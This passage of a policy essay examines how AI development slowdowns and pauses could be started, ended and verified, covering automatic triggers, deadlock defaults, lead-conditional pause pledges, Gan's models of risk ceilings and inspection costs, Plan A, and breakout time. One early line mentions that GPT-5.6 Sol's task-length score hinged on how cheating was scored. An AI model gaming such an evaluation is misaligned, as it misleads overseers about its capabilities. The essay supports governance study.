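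Reimposing a limit also can't undo what happened while it was lifted. A government that stops the next training run still can't recall published weights or make researchers forget a method. So lifting a limit should require stronger evidence than it would if the decision were fully reversible.

### Automatic triggers and case-by-case judgement

Felipecalerof suggests circuit-breakers that impose limits automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, because central decisions are slow and AI progress is fast. An automatic trigger also removes the temptation to wait for one more study. But it doesn't include a check for whether the measurement is wrong. If the trigger had been set at a task length of 40 hours, whether METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol started a slowdown would have depended on how the program scored cheating.

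Whether to halt automatically or wait for a decision depends on how often the alarm is real. If one alarm in ten is real, an automatic halt is worthwhile when continuing through a real alarm does more than nine times as much harm as stopping for a false one. This may well be true for a dangerous training run, especially if the halt is short, like OpenAI's 11-day halt in September.

The argument for imposing limits automatically doesn't support lifting them automatically. A company can usually wait a few weeks for someone to check the evidence, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. Automatic lifting also gives companies the strongest incentive to game the measurement. It therefore seems sensible to allow a measurement to trigger a short halt automatically, but to require a person's judgement to end longer limits. Supporters of faster progress could fairly object that this makes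 a slowdown easier to start than to end. A deadline for deciding whether to lift the limits would partly address that objection.

Another of felipecalerof's suggestions lies between the two. Officials would forecast AI progress and set a schedule in advance for tightening or loosening the limits, which would take effect unless somebody overrode it. Officials would have to act only when events departed from the forecast. Forecasts of AI progress have missed badly in both directions, so they might have to act often.

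### When nobody can decide

Limits can lapse unless someone renews them, or persist unless someone lifts them. Over several reviews, deadlock is more likely to end needed limits under the first default than to prolong unneeded ones under the second. Suppose a review takes place every year and has a 30% chance of ending in deadlock. If the danger lasts five years and limits lapse by default, all five reviews must avoid deadlock to keep the limits in place, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If limits persist by default and AI becomes safe, one successful review is enough to lift them, and the chance that deadlock keeps them in place through three reviews is under 3%.

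This favours limits that persist, as long as a deadlock in one year doesn't change the chance of one the next. In practice, a deadlock often continues because the underlying disagreement does. The whaling moratorium, for example, has outlived its original purpose for some stocks. A permanent deadlock would end lapsing limits at the first review but keep persistent ones in place indefinitely.

Finke considers an agreement with no stop condition, which lasts until all its members consent to end it or some other ground in treaty law applies. He rates it higher than a fixed time limit on accuracy, because members would presumably consent only if the risk had fallen, but lower on preserving sovereignty. Governments may therefore refuse to sign the version that best protects against ending too early.

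A compromise would be to let a deadlock loosen the limits a little. For example, the share of compute for capability research could rise after each review that ends without a decision, first from 5% to 7%. Members who want to keep the limits would have a reason to negotiate, and those who want them gone couldn't end them all at once by refusing to. But if the deadlock lasted long enough, the limits would still disappear without any evidence of safety.

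### Writing the stop condition later

Nobody yet knows how much preparation is enough, and governments may not want to wait to find out. Finke proposes that they agree on the limits now and write the conditions for relaxing them later. He uses the ozone agreements as a model, but in those, countries postponed the limits instead.

A condition written after some years under the limits should be more accurate than one written at the start, because researchers will know by then how the limits have affected safety work, including whether they can make progress without building stronger models.

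However, the negotiations may be harder later. At the start, a government doesn't know exactly which conditions will suit it. Five years on, it can see that a particular test would release its own companies first or keep a rival waiting, and it will bargain for the conditions that favor it. A government that benefits from the default can also just wait. Under Finke's five-year plan, any government that wants the limits gone can do this.

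Governments could reduce this risk by writing a provisional stop condition at the start, which would apply unless they agreed on a better one. It might require approval from a named group of assessors and a minimum period in which no safety assumption failed. It would probably be crude, and some governments would prefer it to any improvement. But companies would know what they had to do to end the limits, and the slowdown would no longer end or continue simply because governments failed to agree.

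## How rival developers and countries limit the conditions

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Some people would therefore have the leader slow down only while it is far enough ahead of its rival, and speed up again if its lead shrinks too much. Under such a condition, a slowdown can end before anyone has made AI safer.

### Pausing only with a lead

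In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The usual argument for requiring a company to pause only when it has a significant lead is that if a careful company pauses, a less careful one may build the dangerous model first. But this rule frees a company from its pledge when the race is close, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November Amodei thought leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the rule would rarely require any of them to pause. Two companies that are level might both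 prefer to pause, yet neither would have to. Each could promise to pause if the other does, but they would need a way to check on each other.

A company can still slow down when its policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Losing the lead may also matter less than the rule implies. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits a company can push others towards better safety practices from second place.

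Amodei applies a similar condition to countries. In his September essay he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down, as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes. In November he estimated that the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months. He wants one or two extra years for safety work, and a slowdown as long as that lead would provide one year at best.

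An agreement with China would remove this limit. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improving AI. President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who takes this literally won't give up any part of a lead, however large.

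### How much time a lead provides

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The second figure is higher because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American models (distillation) and use algorithms discovered in the United States. If American progress stopped, they would soon have less to copy.

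ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion with newer figures. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this idea with a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. For a follower six months behind to need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, copying must account for about 80% of its initial progress. For the same catch-up time, the share must be 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind. Nobody has measured this share, so the 12-month catch-up time is an estimate that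 would be wrong if China depended less on copying.

A government with a one-year lead can't pause for the whole year if it plans to resume before its rival catches up. If it takes three months to find out how far the rival has come and two months to restart training, the government has to decide by month ten whether to resume, based on the rival's progress in month seven. A government that is unsure about the rival will probably resume even earlier.

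Better security can lengthen the time available for a slowdown. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. This partly answers the objection in The New Indian Express that Amodei contradicts himself by wanting both to slow American development and to widen the American lead, because the United States can slow down for longer if Chinese companies can copy less.

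The newspaper makes a better objection, based on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Export controls may therefore gain time without making China more willing to slow down. In his essay, Amodei writes much more about chips than about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

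Slowing down also reduces the lead less than one might expect. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up much of its computing power loses relatively little speed. In Gan's model, a company that gives up three-quarters of its research compute still advances half as fast as before. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

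### How a racing rival changes the choice of limit

A limit that makes the leader safer can make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. Gan compares the chance that either country causes a catastrophe under several limits on the leader. The first column of results covers the case where the danger ends for both countries once one of them reaches AI that outperforms top human experts, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. The second covers the case where the follower's AI remains dangerous until it also reaches that level.

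| Limit on the leader | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger continues until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The cap on risk and the rule about older models slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. The follower's chance to catch up is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which prefers a cap on risk and wants most of the delay to come at high levels of capability. The percentages are only as reliable as the model, but the reason behind them is plausible: delay at a dangerous level helps less if a rival reaches that level unrestrained.

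### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government with a rival may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the limits won't delay AI by more than its lead allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another of Gan's working papers, examines when a government can keep both promises.

In this model, AI companies divide a growing amount of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, both to use and to improve. The government has to set the rules before it knows how productive safety research will be. The least time that safety research needs to bring the final model under the ceiling is

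T = ln(h / c) / (a × g).

Here h is the monthly hazard from using the final model if nobody had done any safety research, c is the ceiling, and g is the fastest rate at which safety knowledge can grow. The variable a is the productivity of safety research, scaled so that the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimates equals 1.

In Gan's example, h is about 57 times c, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the lead allows 12 months of delay, so the limit is 30 months. The safety work fits within that limit at the fitted productivity, but at half that productivity it would take 34 months. If productivity is below about 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), no plan can satisfy both promises.

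Productivity of 0.57 of the fitted value is not enough to make a plan work, because the formula leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan's plan is to spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples during that year, capability research later needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a working plan nor shows that none exists.

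Under the plan, customers would get no computing power for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research's productivity was at least the fitted value, it could use a gentler plan with the same 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable, even if the research became no more productive.

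All of this depends on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of delay. Gan derived the fitted productivity from the group's guess that a cap on risk could reduce the danger to about 40%, and assumed that this was equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the 0.57 also depends on a guess.

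With a guess of 25% instead of 75% for the full-speed risk, and the same ceiling and rate of learning, the formula requires about 10.5 months of safety work instead of 17.2, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.35. The plan gets harder if early safety research becomes less useful as AI improves. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the period, Gan's plan works only if safety research is more productive than the fitted value.

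Even without trustworthy numbers, the formula shows that the two promises may conflict. If safety research is slow, a government will have to abandon one of them, and Amodei's condition about China implies that it would abandon the ceiling. A law containing both promises should specify which one takes priority, or officials will have to choose in the middle of a race.

### When both countries pause

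If both countries pause, neither has to resume just because its lead has run out. The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown by the United States alone could last about a year, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause in both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to about 2%, as long as both comply and the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. With a 24-month pause, the risk is 7% if the first to finish does end the danger for everyone and 79% if it doesn't.

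Each country could still gain by secretly resuming development. Gan therefore asks how long the other country would have to discover this and respond. During a pause, the gap between the countries' models stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it takes less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

Gan assigns invented values to the possible outcomes for each country to see when the countries would still cooperate. Cooperation is worth 2.5, an open race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and the result is an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so cooperating is better when p is at least 32%.

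As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which makes monitoring more expensive. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
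| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, although the gap between their models hasn't changed. Small changes in the example move this date a lot.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
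| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement lasts the full 36 months, even though the model puts its failure in month 31.8. The model no longer applies by then, because the time left in the pause is too short for a cheating country to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

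A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two out of three secret advances would still succeed. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that fear a single successful advance might therefore refuse an agreement that this model predicts they would accept.

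The dates are even less certain than the results about the ceiling and the deadline. The lead and the catch-up time again come from the AI Futures Project, while Gan chose the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring. When Gan replaces the invented chances of catastrophe with those from the simulation, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Cooperation can't start earlier because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart development, and the cheat would know this. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the agreement fails almost at once.

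Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other country passes its frozen frontier. Yet in the same simulation, a leader passed in this way still reaches the final level first if it restarts on schedule. Someone who cares only about who finishes first could therefore be less worried about a secret advance. Either way, if chips accumulate during a pause, the time to answer a secret advance gets shorter. Drafters could respond by tightening inspections as the pause goes on, or by limiting the stock of chips as well as training.

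### The five-year pause in Plan A

The best-known plan for a long joint pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". The group recommends this scenario but does not predict that it will happen. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group had accepted that people can't prevent superintelligence but thought they could delay it until the world was ready. Without the scenario's agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

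Descriptions of the plan mention two halts, the first of which begins when the United States and China agree to stop capability research. hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that each country declares its computing infrastructure and that the whole world stops new training runs, probably by restricting chips to running existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations, once a joint system of regulation is in place. Under this system, which the plan calls total research transparency, frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

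The second halt depends on capability. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. The 2040 restart is part of the story rather than an expiry date. The pause may continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors.

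The two halts therefore have different stop conditions. The first ends when governments have adopted a set of rules, as the pause on gain-of-function research did. The second is supposed to end when AI is safe enough, and someone has to decide when that is.

A 60-month pause would last more than three times as long as the 18.9 months for which cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Gan also gives a formula for two equal countries. If each would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead in secret at the start of the pause, it would need only about 16 days by month 60. This assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would give each country about a thousand times as much as at the start. Companies would be unlikely to buy that many chips if they weren't allowed to train with them, so 16 days is probably far too short. But the result suggests that a pause of this length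 needs a limit on chips.

Gan's model differs from Plan A in other ways. Countries in the model pause when AI can fully automate software engineering, while those in Plan A pause at a higher level of capability, where AI could speed up a secret programme more. Plan A's inspections are much stricter than countries could manage today, which should make cheating easier to catch. But publishing every algorithm would also make the two countries more alike, and in Gan's model the leader has less time to respond when the follower relies less on copying.

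The AI Futures Project proposes dealing with the overhang of unused chips through "mutually assured compute destruction", which would leave neither country with the chips to race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that if the deal broke down and the chips survived, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. That added danger matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in extinction. But for someone who puts that risk at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent runaway progress, a failed agreement could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

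### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Diplomats call this interval the breakout time. In September 2026, a supporter of a pause suggested defining the limit on AI in the same way. Governments would ask how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, instead of asking whether the permitted model is dangerous.

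This would fix a weakness of ordinary capability limits. A harmless model can still be so useful for AI research that its owner could build a dangerous successor before inspectors noticed. A limit at 80% of the dangerous level is less cautious than it sounds, because AI helps to build better AI, so the last fifth of the way may take much less time than the fifth before it.

The proposed minimum breakout time is an estimated two to three years. The true figure has to be at least one year because human institutions are slow, and the estimate has to be longer than that because forecasts are poor. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or by reducing the number of chips that anyone may own. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, governments would have to lower the capability limit and might have to order companies to destroy the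 weights of previously legal models.

The target would be hard to reach from today's position. The proposal's author thinks AI is one to two years from being able to improve itself without human help, and that published models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. If companies destroyed every private model that was ahead of the published ones, AI would be roughly 18 to 32 months from that danger, which might not reach even the lower end of the target. The rest would have to come from restrictions on chips, because nobody can recall a published model.

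Measuring breakout time is also harder for AI than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to finish enriching it. For AI, they would have to forecast the progress of a secret project, which is much less reliable. Still, breakout time is the right measure for governments that worry about cheating, because they can compare it directly with the time they need to detect a violation and respond. Gan's calculation implies that a fixed capability limit can't keep breakout time constant while chips accumulate.

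### Whether inspectors could verify a slowdown now

Everyone in this debate agrees that a joint slowdown requires inspection, but they disagree about whether inspection is possible yet. Sceptics believe that governments won't accept monitoring equipment that could leak secrets, and that equipment that protects secrets isn't reliable enough. A state could tamper with the chips or disguise one kind of computation as another. On this view, an agreement may have to wait years for the technical research. The employees who signed the July letter also asked for tools that have yet to be developed.

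AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors can do most of the checking. It describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk through data centres, question staff, and read messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most companies already keep such records, and some even log employees' keystrokes. To find secret data centres, inspectors would compare chipmakers' sales with the chips each country had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

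The New Indian Express considers a speed limit on self-improving AI much harder to verify than past arms treaties. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which countries could count by satellite. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

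That is true, but whole-lab inspection would put inspectors inside the lab, so the real disagreement is about access. AI Frontiers argues that China and the United States would lose little by granting it, since spies can already steal most of what an AI company knows. This argument gets weaker as security improves, and both Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to improve it. A company that could keep its methods secret would lose much more by admitting a rival's inspectors. The cost of monitoring in Gan's model doesn't include this loss of secrets, so the real cost could be higher.

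How ready inspectors are also depends on what they have to verify. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies, perhaps helped by protected whistleblowers, would be enough to verify compliance with American rules. For an agreement with China, it wants devices that monitor traffic between chips, because a state can cheat in ways a company can't. Without such preparation, governments that had to pause together might each have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. A crude pause may therefore be verifiable now, at great expense, but a slowdown that lets companies serve customers and do some research needs either better equipment or the kind of access that AI Frontiers describes.

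Inspectors also can't make a government act on what they find. Plan A describes ways its own proposal could fail, and in many of them the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or officials approve a training run because they want it to succeed. A government that has to restart quickly when its rival cheats faces a similar temptation to explain the evidence away, since admitting the violation would mean ending the agreement.
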